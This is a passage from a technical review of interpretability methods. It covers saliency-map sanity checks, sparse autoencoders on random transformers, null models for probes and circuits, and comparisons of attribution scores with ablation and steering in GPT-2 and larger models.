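The gradient and GradCAM passed the weight test. Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed, because their maps hardly changed however many layers had random weights. For integrated gradients and input times gradient, the result depended on the measure. Rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random when it was computed on signed values, but stayed high on absolute values. The two measures of visual structure also stayed high, and the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of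 randomization. Many saliency maps show only absolute values, so a viewer would see little change.

Shuffled labels produced a similar pattern. Gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially. Integrated gradients changed sign but kept the shape of the digit, and guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of it. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such maps for those of a properly trained network. This test is harder to interpret than the weight test. A network that memorises each image's shuffled label still has to use the digit's strokes, because the rest of the image is blank, so a map that highlights the strokes may be right for both networks.

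### Where the picture comes from

A map can look sensible even when the network has learned nothing, because its structure can come from the image. Adebayo and colleagues show this with a network that slides one small random filter over an image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to active units. In a uniform area all the units are in the same state, so every pixel gets the same gradient. Near an edge some units change state, so the gradient changes too.

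A single row of pixels can show this. Suppose five dark pixels with value 1 are followed by five bright ones with value 3, and the random filter multiplies the left neighbour by −1, the pixel itself by 2 and the right neighbour by −0.5. A unit in the dark stretch receives 0.5 and one in the bright stretch 1.5, so both are on. The unit at the last dark pixel receives −1 + 2 − 1.5 = −0.5 and is off. Away from the ends of the row, the gradient is therefore 0.5 everywhere except at the three pixels connected to that unit, where it is 1.5, −1.5 and 1. Even though the filter is untrained, a map of the gradient's absolute values is flat with a bright mark at the edge between the dark and bright pixels.

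This derivation covers one layer. Adebayo and colleagues only suggest that something similar may happen in deep networks, but the plain gradient of Inception v3 changed enough to pass the random-weights check.

Maps from integrated gradients and input times gradient get structure more directly, from the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ in their formulas. With a black baseline, this factor is zero across the blank background of a digit image, so if the gradient is pure noise, the result is noise in the shape of a digit. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, computed integrated gradients with and without this factor. Without it, maps from an Inception network looked random from the third stage of randomisation onwards, and their SSIM with the original was about half as high as with it.

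Guided backpropagation has no such factor. Adebayo and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Nie and colleagues, who found that the method partly reconstructs its input under certain conditions, including when the weights are random Gaussian. The result looks like a good explanation of the photograph because it is an approximate copy of it.

### The result depends on the task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the standard datasets make the weight test unfair. An MNIST image contains only a digit, and an ImageNet photograph usually has one centred object. If a random network responds to the only object in the picture, its map will resemble the trained network's map even when the saliency method is working well. The choice of task confounds the comparison because it affects both the trained network and the test images.

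Their corrected measure averages over tasks. Write S(x; M) for the map of image x in network M, M_t for a network trained on task t, and M′ for a random one. The effect of training on the map is then

Λ(x) = Σ over t of [ S(x; M_t) − S(x; M′) ] × Pr(t | x)

where Pr(t | x) is the probability that the image came from task t. The original test amounts to using only the ordinary task.

Yona and Greenfeld then built tasks in which the right map is known and differs from an outline of everything in the image. In one, half the digits had their bottom half deleted, and the network had to detect the deletion. In another, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit image, then trained one network to identify the addition and another to identify the digit, both to 99% accuracy. In a third, they put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended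 only on the photograph from a fixed group of five classes. A network fine-tuned on these pairs reached about 77% accuracy. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted the espresso in the fine-tuned network and both photographs in a random one, so both methods passed.

The evidence consists of example maps compared by eye, a practice the original paper warned against. But a few clear examples are enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation ignores the weights altogether. On ordinary photographs, though, a user still can't tell a trained network from a random one by looking at the method's map. The corrected measure also has a weakness, since anyone can add a task on which a favoured method passes. Yona and Greenfeld themselves conclude that the check may be too weak to rank the available methods.

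Results for text differ again. Kokhlikyan and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer BERT to classify sentences as positive or negative, then randomised its layers from the top down. The median cosine similarity between the old and new integrated gradients scores was close to zero, with or without the input factor. They give two reasons. A word's embedding has no visible outline to carry over into the scores, and each word's score is the sum of the scores for all the numbers in its embedding, so positive and negative noise tends to cancel. Their averages cover only ten sentences, but the explanation is plausible, and it means that a method's failure on images is no reason to reject it for text.

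Passing this check shows only that the explanation depends on the weights. Even a method that scrambled the weights into a meaningless pattern of pixels would pass. The highlighted pixels may not matter to the output; the map could mark a watermark the classifier ignores. Passing is also compatible with implementation invariance, because randomising the weights changes the network's outputs.

### Readable features in a random transformer

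Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) face a similar problem, because researchers often judge them by whether people or language models can describe their features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they used the trained model and three random versions. One was the model before training. The other two had weights drawn at random with the same mean and variance as the trained weights, but one of them kept the trained embeddings.

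They scored 100 features from each SAE automatically. A language model read passages in which a feature was active and wrote a description. It then saw passages with certain tokens marked and had to judge from the description whether the marks were in the right places. The score is the chance that a correctly marked passage ranks above an incorrectly marked one, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

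For the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped across layers. The gap was wider in smaller models, and Heap and colleagues note that earlier work on a one-layer transformer had separated trained from random quite well. A control shows that the score does measure something. When the researchers replaced the embedding of each token occurrence with fresh random numbers, scores fell to near chance, even though the model was fully trained.

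The control also suggests why the random models did so well. In a random transformer, the word "trainers" still enters as the same list of numbers each time, and the layers transform it in the same way. If the input is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz with most of z equal to zero, then multiplying by any weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The directions change but the sparse pattern z stays the same, and an SAE can find it. Heap and colleagues found in toy experiments that random networks may even make such patterns sparser. One feature from the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model responded to "trainers" and another to "papers". Both are easy to describe because the structure was already in the input, which is also why an edge map is easy to recognise.

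Heap and colleagues were able to separate trained from random models with a different measure, how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, while in random ones it stayed low because most features responded to only one or a few tokens. Some features of the trained model were active on many different words and still had accurate descriptions, as one would expect of features that represent abstract concepts. So SAEs do find something in trained models that they don't find in random ones, but the difference may not show up in an average readability score.

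### Random parts inside the autoencoder

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the language model's trained weights and randomizes parts of the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which computes how active each feature is, and a decoder, which holds each feature's direction dᵢ. The study freezes either the encoder or the decoder at random values and trains the rest. In a looser version, the "soft-frozen" decoder, each direction can move during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

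They compared the SAEs on four measures, using the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the SAE reproduces. The readability score is how accurately a language model predicts which passages activate a feature, given the feature's description. Probing accuracy measures how well the single best feature detects a concept such as sentiment. For causal editing, they trained a mask to choose which feature values to copy from one word to another. After a successful edit, for example, the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

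Readability was nearly the same for the fully trained SAE (0.90) and the SAE with a soft-frozen decoder (0.88). The other results, below, are for the same type of SAE at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 160 features active at a time.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
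| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues' claim that the baselines match fully trained SAEs is somewhat too strong. Their main comparison uses the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline is best on every measure. Across layers, models and types of SAE, full training gave a statistically significant advantage in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

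The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a similarity of 0.6 to a real feature at right angles to that start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Korznikov and colleagues put the chance of any decoder direction being able to reach a given feature exactly below 10⁻³¹⁵, but a partial match may be enough to score well. They tested stricter limits too, and at 0.95 the editing score was still 0.68 and probing accuracy was 0.64. These results suggest that full training improves the scores much less than one would hope.

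Their other experiment used artificial data, so the correct answer was known. They generated activations from 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four types of SAE to recover the directions. When all directions were equally common, three of the four types explained about two thirds of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions; one found only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth type, TopK, which fixes the number of active features for each input, recovered 99.9%. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real data, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others recovered 7% to 9%, mostly the most common ones. The share of variance an SAE explains is therefore weak evidence that it has found the right directions.

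### Why ablation and patching are in a different position

A readability score measures whether a description predicts when a feature is active. Scoring doesn't involve changing the feature and checking the effect on the model's output, so a feature can score perfectly and have no effect. In the random transformers, for example, features have clear descriptions even though there is no learned behaviour for them to contribute to.

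Ablation or patching would still measure a real change in a random network's output. But the network would have no skill to explain, and the logit difference between a right and a wrong answer would have no consistent sign to restore. A random network is therefore less likely to produce a misleading patching result than a misleading readable feature.

The causal editing scores show the limits of this defence. The edits changed what the model wrote because the activations came from a trained model and the researchers had trained a mask to pick useful features. This supports the claim that the chosen features together carry a city's country, but it does not show that the model stores the country in those units, since SAEs with random parts could do the same job. Researchers can be misled when they search through many components or mappings and report the one that fits. *The Dead Salmons of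 AI Interpretability* cites work in which methods for matching a network's activity to the steps of a proposed algorithm found matches in random networks.

### Choosing a null model

The salmon in that paper's title comes from a 2009 neuroscience study. Researchers put a dead fish in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in them, because the analysis did not correct for the number of regions tested. The usual safeguard is a null model, a version of the system that lacks whatever the explanation claims to have found. One runs the whole analysis on many null models and counts how often they do as well as the real one. With B of them,

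p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the real score) / (B + 1)

Twenty null models are enough for a p-value just under 0.05, if none of them reaches the real score.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this check to probes, simple classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer of BERT, but at no layer were they statistically distinguishable from probes on 100 randomised copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did better than the random copies. In Pythia-160m, a probe for the location of places explained about 45% of the variance from the embeddings alone. With random layers, this fell to 38% by the last layer, while with trained layers it rose slightly, a clear difference. Guessing is a poor baseline here because comparing against it credits the network with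 information that was already in the words.

One null model for a circuit is a network with the same design but without what it learned in training. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a test of this kind on a small transformer that continues repeated sequences. The researchers shuffled the numbers inside each attention head's weights, which disrupts the computation but keeps the typical size of the activations. They then ran three search methods on the shuffled network and scored each candidate circuit by how closely it reproduced the original network's outputs. This target matters because a circuit could match a random network's own outputs without explaining any behaviour. All three methods came much closer to the target with the trained network. But when removed activations were replaced with zeros, two of the methods also moved closer to it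 with the shuffled network, which suggests that they can find circuits that aren't there.

Another null model keeps the trained network and draws random circuits from it. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) built these by adding random paths from input to output until the circuit reached a chosen size. They tested four published circuits from language models, and two from transformers that a compiler had built from known programs. Two of the published circuits, both from GPT-2 small, were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. The other two, from toy models, were more faithful than random circuits containing 30%. Shi and colleagues conclude that the circuits are far from random. The published circuits did less well on stricter tests. None of the four performed as well as the full model, and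 the circuit for picking a later year than the one in the prompt could lose about half its connections without becoming less faithful. The two compiled circuits passed all the stricter tests.

Comparing a circuit with random circuits from the same model shows whether the chosen connections matter more than others. It doesn't account for the search, which may have considered thousands of candidates. Running the same search on a randomised network does, because it has the same opportunity to find something by luck. A convincing circuit should beat both null models. Even then, it may not be the only one that does. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that changing only the order in which a standard search visits the attention heads within each layer produced substantially different circuits.

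## Sentiment in GPT-2: Shapley values against ablation and steering

An attribution score can depend on the trained weights and still poorly predict what happens when someone changes the component it scores. Testing this requires scoring some components, intervening on the same components, and comparing the results. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) did this in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* for sparse autoencoder (SAE) features in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. The attribution methods ranked the features similarly, but their rankings matched the measured effects only weakly.

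### Scoring and changing the same features

The task was to classify sentences from SST-2, a collection of film reviews, as positive or negative. Xie and Al-Moubayed ran each sentence through GPT-2 and recorded the layer 7 activations at the last token. They used an SAE to convert these activations into 32,768 features, most of them zero. GPT-2 doesn't output a sentiment label, so they trained two probes to predict the label from the features. The linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the features, got 76% of validation sentences right. The nonlinear probe, a small network with 32 hidden units, got 74%. The main comparison covers the 116 features that had a nonzero weight in the linear probe and were active in at least 5% of validation sentences.

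Since the SAE features are the probe's inputs, input attribution methods apply to them directly. Xie and Al-Moubayed computed SHAP, integrated gradients and input times gradient, using 100 training sentences as the baseline, and averaged each feature's signed scores over 2,000 other sentences. They also tried using the linear probe's weight for each feature as a score, which requires no extra computation. For the nonlinear probe, they used the overall size of the feature's weights, which has no sign.

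The main intervention was steering. They added a fixed amount to one feature on the last token, scaled to that feature's typical activity, and let GPT-2 continue from there. They then measured the change in the logit difference between "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word. The comparison run also passed through the SAE, so the SAE's reconstruction error did not count as an effect.

Xie and Al-Moubayed then measured each method's faithfulness in two ways. Faithfulness on size is the rank correlation between the absolute values of the scores and the effects. Faithfulness on direction is the same correlation with the signs kept. The two can differ completely. If three features have effects of 3, 1 and −2, and a method scores them −3, −1 and 2, its correlation is 1 on size and −1 on direction. An analyst choosing which features to inspect mainly needs size, while anyone who wants to steer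 the model towards an answer also needs direction.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) make this point more generally in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. They argue that the word "faithful" leaves open what an explanation claims about the model, which comparisons test the claim, and how to combine the results. They also show that any two of three standard measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. A report that a method is faithful is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the measure used.

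### Agreement between methods

The table gives the correlations with the measured steering effects across all 116 features. Asterisks mark results that remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

| Probe | Score | Size | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP, integrated gradients, input times gradient | 0.26* | −0.05 |
| Linear | Probe weight | 0.10 | 0.41* |
| Nonlinear | SHAP | 0.28* | −0.16 |
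| Nonlinear | Integrated gradients | 0.28* | −0.05 |
| Nonlinear | Input times gradient | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Nonlinear | Size of probe weights | −0.01 | no sign |

On the nonlinear probe, the attribution methods agreed much better with each other than with the effects. The rank correlation was 0.80 between integrated gradients and input times gradient, 0.62 between integrated gradients and SHAP, and 0.42 between SHAP and input times gradient.

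The linear probe shows why such agreement is weak evidence. For a linear function, all three methods reduce to the same formula,

scoreⱼ(x) = wⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ)

where wⱼ is the probe's weight for feature j, xⱼ the feature's activity and μⱼ its average over the baseline sentences. Their agreement is perfect by algebra and would be just as perfect if GPT-2 ignored every one of the features. The nonlinear probe breaks the identity, but the methods still explain the same probe with the same baseline sentences, so they have a lot in common before anyone looks at the data. Sarpong and Commey treat a disagreement as informative only when the methods share such choices, but methods that share all of them also have little opportunity to disagree.

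Agreement between methods means more when they work differently. Arora and colleagues compared how methods rank components in models with up to eight billion parameters. Direct patching, which intervenes on the model, gave rankings similar to those from learned masks and the better gradient methods. The weaker gradient methods differed from these mainly on MLP blocks. In the sentiment study, none of the methods that agreed intervened on the model.

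Xie and Al-Moubayed count four significant results out of eight for the linear probe, but three of the four are the same result under different names. They also repeated the analysis on ten random draws of 20 features, and none of the 150 tests was significant after a pooled correction. This is not strong evidence against a relationship, since 20 features are too few to detect a correlation of 0.28 reliably. The average correlations over the ten draws were close to those in the full set for the linear probe (0.26 for size) and somewhat lower for SHAP on the nonlinear probe (0.19). With 116 features, a correlation of 0.28 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.10 to 0.44, so a relationship with size is likely, but it is probably weak.

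### Averages that cancel

The formula for the linear probe also suggests why the attribution scores did so badly on direction. A feature's average score over many sentences is wⱼ times the difference between its average activity in those sentences and in the baseline sentences. Both sets come from random splits of the same reviews, so the expected difference is zero, and any observed difference is sampling error with an arbitrary sign.

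Suppose a feature has a weight of 2 and is active, at strength 1, in one sentence out of ten, so its average activity is 0.1. It scores 1.8 in the sentence where it is active and −0.2 in each of the other nine, for a total of zero. If its average activity in the 100 baseline sentences were 0.12 instead, its average score would be 2 × (0.1 − 0.12) = −0.04, which is negative even though its weight in the probe is positive.

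The probe weight keeps its sign. Adding one unit to the feature changes the probe's output by this weight, which is close to what steering does. So the difference between 0.41 and −0.05 probably reflects the averaging more than any defect in SHAP's explanation of a single sentence. With the nonlinear probe, the cancellation may be incomplete because a feature's effect can depend on the other features.

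Xie and Al-Moubayed directly tested the effect of averaging by comparing global scores (the averages) with local scores (for one sentence). For each of 100 sentences, they took the 20 features with the largest local SHAP scores and the 20 with the largest global ones, ablated each feature, and correlated both kinds of score with the effects of ablation.

| Probe and question | All candidates: local / global | Active features only: local / global |
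|---|---|---|
| Linear, size | 0.41 / −0.27 | 0.20 / 0.29 |
| Linear, direction | 0.14 / −0.16 | 0.14 / −0.31 |
| Nonlinear, size | 0.35 / −0.22 | 0.08 / 0.37 |
| Nonlinear, direction | 0.10 / −0.24 | 0.09 / −0.44 |

Across all candidate features, local scores appear to predict effect sizes far better than global scores do, but the comparison is confounded. Many features with large global scores are inactive in any particular sentence, so ablating them there has no effect. Local scores tend to be small for inactive features, so they can predict effect sizes fairly well just by tracking which features are active. When Xie and Al-Moubayed kept only the active features, this advantage disappeared for the linear probe and reversed for the nonlinear one.

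The advantage on direction remained under this control. The formula predicts this, because an active feature is usually above its average, so its local score has the same sign as its weight. But the local correlations are only 0.09 and 0.14, and most of the gap comes from global scores that point in the wrong direction. All 100 sentences share one set of global scores, so a sign that is wrong by chance is wrong in every sentence. The p-values for the gap are below 10⁻¹⁴, but they treat the sentences as independent, so they do not rule out such a chance error.

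### Inserted and deleted sentiment

Nobody knows which features should matter in ordinary reviews, so a low correlation could mean that the attributions are poor or that the experiment is too crude to detect good ones. Xie and Al-Moubayed therefore introduced changes whose direction they knew. In one set of 100 pairs, they took sentences with exactly one word from a list of sentiment words and deleted that word. In another, they took sentences with no words from the list and added a short clause like "it was awful".

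GPT-2's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" moved in the expected direction in 77% of the deletions and 70% of the insertions. This readout works, but it misses about a quarter of the changes, which limits how well any score could match it.

They then checked whether the features whose activity the edit had changed received larger attribution scores. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen changed feature scores higher than a randomly chosen unchanged one, so guessing gives 0.5. Local SHAP reached 0.792 for insertions and 0.520 for deletions. Its scores also correlated more strongly with ablation effects in the edited sentence for insertions (0.54) than for deletions (0.25).

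Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads its effect over many features, each of which moves too little to detect. A simpler explanation is that the baseline for the scores is an average review, not the original sentence. In the example above, inserting a word that activates the feature gives the feature a score of 1.8. Deleting the word leaves the feature at zero, with a score of −0.2, the same as in any sentence that never contained the word. Using the original sentence as the baseline would fix this, but Xie and Al-Moubayed rejected that option because the scores would then be proportional to the change they were supposed to detect.

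The two kinds of edit also differ in position. The inserted word always comes at the end of the text, next to the token where the study reads the features, while a deleted word can come from anywhere in the sentence. Global scores, which are the same for every sentence, did exactly as well on insertions as local scores (0.792), so part of the success may come from features that score highly in general and respond to the added clause. The asymmetry is a good reason to distrust attribution for finding what is missing from a text, but it is weaker evidence about how GPT-2 represents absence.

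### A probe between the scores and the model

The attributions explain the output of a probe, while the interventions measure the output of GPT-2. Someone could explain the probe perfectly and still be wrong about GPT-2, which was never trained on the review labels and may not use the features that predict them. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this design deliberately, because they considered the explanation to be nominally about the language model. This is reasonable, since people do draw conclusions about models from probes. But the low correlations are therefore evidence against the whole procedure of fitting a probe and attributing its output, not against SHAP alone. A direct test of SHAP would have used it to score the features for their effect on the "wonderful" and "awful" logits.

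Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, ran a similar test with gradients on GPT-2 and three larger models (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B). Their eleven tasks included naming capitals, finding antonyms and doing arithmetic. They predicted the effect of ablating each SAE feature both from the gradient of the model's own output (the log-probability of the correct answer), as attribution patching does, and from a linear probe fitted to that output. Where ablation had any effect, the gradient predicted its sign in 91% to 97% of cases and the probe in 17% to 35%.

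The probe's figures partly reflect the scoring, which counts a prediction of zero as a miss. The probe uses only the final token, so it predicts no change for a feature that is active only on earlier ones. When the probe and the gradient both predicted changes large enough to matter, their signs differed in 15% to 46% of cases, depending on the model, which is a smaller but still serious gap.

Since the probe and the gradient had the same target, Guo and colleagues show that matching the target quantity is not enough. A probe learns which features vary together with the output, and a feature can do that without influencing it. In their simplest example, two features are always equal and the model uses only the second. A probe on the first predicts the output perfectly, with a slope of 1, yet changing the first feature alone does nothing. They prove that the gap always splits into three parts:

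probe's prediction − first-order effect = slope error + omitted-variable term − covariance term

The slope error arises when the output is nonlinear, so that the trend across prompts differs from the model's sensitivity on each prompt. The omitted-variable term covers cases like the pair of equal features. The covariance term appears when the size of the edit and the model's sensitivity to it vary together across prompts. This term is zero for steering by a fixed amount, but not generally for ablation, which removes more from some prompts than others.

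On GPT-2, the gradient's predictions had an average correlation of 0.94 with the ablation effects within each task. This number isn't directly comparable to the 0.28 from the sentiment study, because the tasks and the method of comparison differ. But it makes it unlikely that GPT-2's features are simply too nonlinear for attribution to work, and suggests that the probe is a large part of the problem.

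### Larger models

The sentiment study covers one small model, one layer, one SAE and one task, and its readout is a choice between two words. In other work from 2026, researchers compared attribution with intervention in larger models, and the results depended heavily on the model and the measure.

Guo and colleagues found that the gradient predicted the signs of the effects about equally well in all four of their models, but its correlation with the effects was 0.97 on Llama and 0.57 to 0.60 on the two Gemma models. Here too, the size and direction of an effect were not equally easy to predict, but in this case direction was easier. The gradient matched the effect of very small steering steps almost exactly, but when the push was five times a feature's highest observed activity, the error exceeded half the estimate for most of the features their discovery method had selected.

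In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) ranked features in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct by how closely they aligned with a truth probe, and again by the size of their gradients for the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. They then ablated sets of 16 features and counted how often the model's answer changed.

| Features ablated | Answers changed |
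|---|---|
| Chosen by probe alignment and activity together | 17.6% |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| Largest gradients | 5.4% |
| Random | 0.8% |

The poor result for gradients seems to contradict Guo and colleagues, but the two studies used different scores. Tiwari and colleagues ranked features by the gradient alone, without multiplying by activity. A feature can have a large gradient and be almost inactive, so ablating it changes little. They also took absolute values, which mixed features that push towards "True" with features that push towards "False" and made the ranking a poor guide to their combined effect. When they ablated more of the features that ranked high on both lists, the share of changed answers rose to 31% with 96 features and then fell to 10% with 126, because the last ones pushed the other way. The success of the top row shows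 that probes can help to find influential features, provided the selection takes activity into account.

Multiplying by activity does not always solve the problem. *LLM Forensics* (2026), a study of hidden triggers in language models, used gradient times activation to rank features by how much they contributed to French over English output. Steering with any one of the top three features produced French at most 3% of the time, and ablating all three raised the rate of French from 71% to 77% instead of lowering it. The target quantities differed here too, since the score measured a difference between logits and the tests measured whole responses.

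Even with a shared target, the quality of the estimate varies. In 303 feature ablations in Pythia-410M, *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) found a correlation of 0.987 between the sizes of the attribution patching estimates and the measured effects. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared attribution patching with activation patching in two models that control robots. The rank correlation was 0.97 in GR00T N1.7 but 0.10 in π0.5, which is not significantly different from zero. The method was the same in both, so the estimate still needs to be checked in each new model, even after a good match in another.

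The check can take fairly little compute. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) give a GPT-2 example in which four components accounted for 80% of the total error. Errors on a single prompt also tended to share a sign, so Zhang et al. patched a small sample of components exactly and shifted the remaining estimates by the sample's median error. This reduced the average error by up to 26% on Gemma-2-9B, compared with spending the same computing time on exact tests of the largest estimates. Across many prompts for one factual task, corrections learned from earlier prompts reduced the error in each component's average effect by 75% to 79%. The size of the likely error was enough to choose which components to test, but correcting the untested ones also required its sign.

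## Learning a rule from examples: which example does the model use?

In the sentiment study, nobody could say in advance which features should matter in an ordinary review. This problem is easier to avoid with in-context learning, where a language model picks up a task from worked examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) wrote prompts in which a single example determines the rule, then checked whether input attribution identified that example.

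### One decisive example

A short version of such a prompt is

aa → aaaa, nn → nnnn, ttt → ttttt, bb → bbbb, x → ?

Most of these examples fit both "add two letters" and "double the number of letters." Only ttt → ttttt rules out doubling, which would give six letters. The answer is therefore xxx rather than xx, and the third example should get the highest score.

Four other tasks have the same design. In one, phrases combine "like" or "love" with a city or an animal, and the True or False label depends on either the verb or the object. A sixth task is key-value recall, such as a → 6, g → 3, w → 5, g → ?, where the model only has to find the earlier g.

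Each task has 360 questions, with 10, 50 or 100 examples per prompt. When a task has two possible rules, each is correct in half of the questions. The key example can be anywhere except first, because the second example would then determine the rule. Ye and colleagues tested six open models from the Gemma-2, Llama-2 and Mistral families, with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned nearly all of them on each task separately and left out questions that a model got wrong.

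The comparison covers four attribution methods. Input erasure blocks all attention to an example and records how much the model's preference for the right answer over the rival answer falls. The other three methods are gradient norm, input times gradient, and integrated gradients, which score an example by summing over its tokens. Gradient norm is plain saliency, which adds up the absolute gradients for each token. A method succeeds if it ranks the key example first. A looser measure also accepts second place, since the model may need to compare the key example with another. With ten examples, guessing succeeds 10% of the time on the first measure and 20% on the looser one.

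### When erasure misses the key example

Erasure generally did best, but its accuracy varied greatly between tasks. The table gives results for Gemma-2-2B, including how often the model was still right without the key example.

| Task (rule A or rule B) | Right without key example, A / B | Erasure ranks it first / in top two |
|---|---|---|
| Add or multiply | 34.5% / 65.5% | 92.2% / 93.1% |
| Letter's position or odd one out | 98.0% / 0.5% | 56.0% / 58.2% |
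| Verb or object | 100% / 0% | 50.3% / 56.1% |
| Verb tense or first word | 98.0% / 2.0% | 50.0% / 52.5% |
| Adjective or capital letters | 68.5% / 31.5% | 51.1% / 59.0% |

In three of the tasks, the model almost always uses the same default rule when the examples are ambiguous. When that rule is correct, removing the key example changes nothing, so erasure cannot identify it. If erasure always found the key example when the default was wrong and did no better than chance when the default was right, it would rank the key example first in 55% of questions and in the top two in 60%, close to the figures for these tasks. This explanation fits the last row less well, because the default there is about as weak as in the first row but erasure does far worse. Differences in the model's confidence on each prompt, which accuracy does not measure, may account for this.

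Ye and colleagues treat the default rules as a limitation of erasure. But if the model would have given the same answer without the example, a score near zero correctly describes the effect of removing it. The benchmark counts that score as an error because it defines the right explanation by the logic of the task.

Changing the key example's label would have a different effect from removing the example. With all the examples present, Gemma-2-2B answered every verb-or-object question correctly, whichever rule applied. Suppose the key example is "like [animal]" and the question is "love [city]". Changing the example's label from True to False changes the rule from verb to object, and the correct answer from False to True. Since the model is right under both rules, its answer must change too. The answer therefore depends on the key example's label even in questions where removing the example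 wouldn't change the answer. An explanation that calls an example important needs to state whether the answer depends on the example's label or on its presence.

The high score on add-or-multiply is also weaker evidence for erasure than it seems. Ye and colleagues built the tasks to be unsolvable without the key example, and they acknowledge that this favours erasure. In an ordinary prompt, several examples usually support the same rule, so removing any one of them may do little, like removing one input from an OR. The fine-tuning is a smaller concern because Ye and colleagues found similar patterns in the original models, though with low scores on the last three tasks in the table. Still, training on 1,200 prompts per task may have changed how the models solve it, including which rule they use by default.

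### Gradient scores on long prompts

Of the three gradient-based methods, gradient norm was usually the most accurate, and integrated gradients was the least accurate on all six tasks. Every method did poorly on the last three tasks in the table, and some often failed even on key-value recall. A default rule can't explain those key-value failures, because only one example in the prompt pairs g with a number.

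Ye and colleagues suspect that integrated gradients does poorly because of the path it uses. Halfway between a baseline of zeros and the prompt, every embedding has half its normal size, and the model may no longer treat the result as the same task. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes the related objection that models never learn to read a zero or padding embedding as missing information. When Ye and colleagues tried padding tokens as the baseline, the results were even worse than with zeros. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to integrated gradients, which explained only the probability of the right answer, while the other methods explained the difference between the right answer and its rival.

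Gradient-based methods tended to do worse on larger models, while asking the model which example had helped most tended to work better, especially on key-value recall. Adding examples to the prompt favored the gradient-based methods instead. In Gemma-2-2B, their accuracy held steady or improved as prompts grew from 10 to 100 examples, even though the chance of a random ranking placing the right example in its top two fell from 20% to 2%. The model's own answers became less accurate.

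Gradients also save the most computation on long prompts. According to *Jevidence* (2026), removing one unit at a time takes one run per unit plus one for the full prompt, so 100 examples need 101 runs. A gradient needs one forward and one backward pass. *Jevidence* also points out that blocking attention does not fully hide a token in models with linear-attention layers, such as some Qwen models, because these layers have no attention weights to block. Hiding a token in those models requires deleting the text instead.

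*TracLLM* (2025), by contrast, found that nearly the same score, the sum of gradient norms over each text in a long context, performed poorly because of noise. Length is one possible reason for the difference, because a sum of absolute values grows with the number of tokens and so favours long passages, while the examples in the synthetic tasks are all short. Ye and colleagues saw the same overall pattern when they used each example's highest token score instead of the sum, so length is unlikely to explain their own results.

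All four methods did badly when the model reasoned in writing before it answered. Ye and colleagues tested this on add-or-multiply with an instruction-trained version of Gemma-2-27B, and scored only the final answer. Erasure ranked the key example first in 11.3% of cases and gradient norm in 12.4%, both close to guessing. Erasure gave 82% of its score to the written reasoning. That may well be right, because once the model has written down the rule, it can get the final answer from that text. Finding the key example would require explaining the earlier step where the model wrote the rule.

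### Heads that copy and heads that carry the task

Mechanistic work on in-context learning has concentrated on two kinds of attention head. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it. This is exactly what key-value recall needs: at the second g, the head attends to the 3 that followed the first. A function-vector head carries a compact signal of the task itself, such as "give the antonym". To find such heads, researchers average a head's output over many prompts for one task, insert the average into prompts with shuffled labels, and measure

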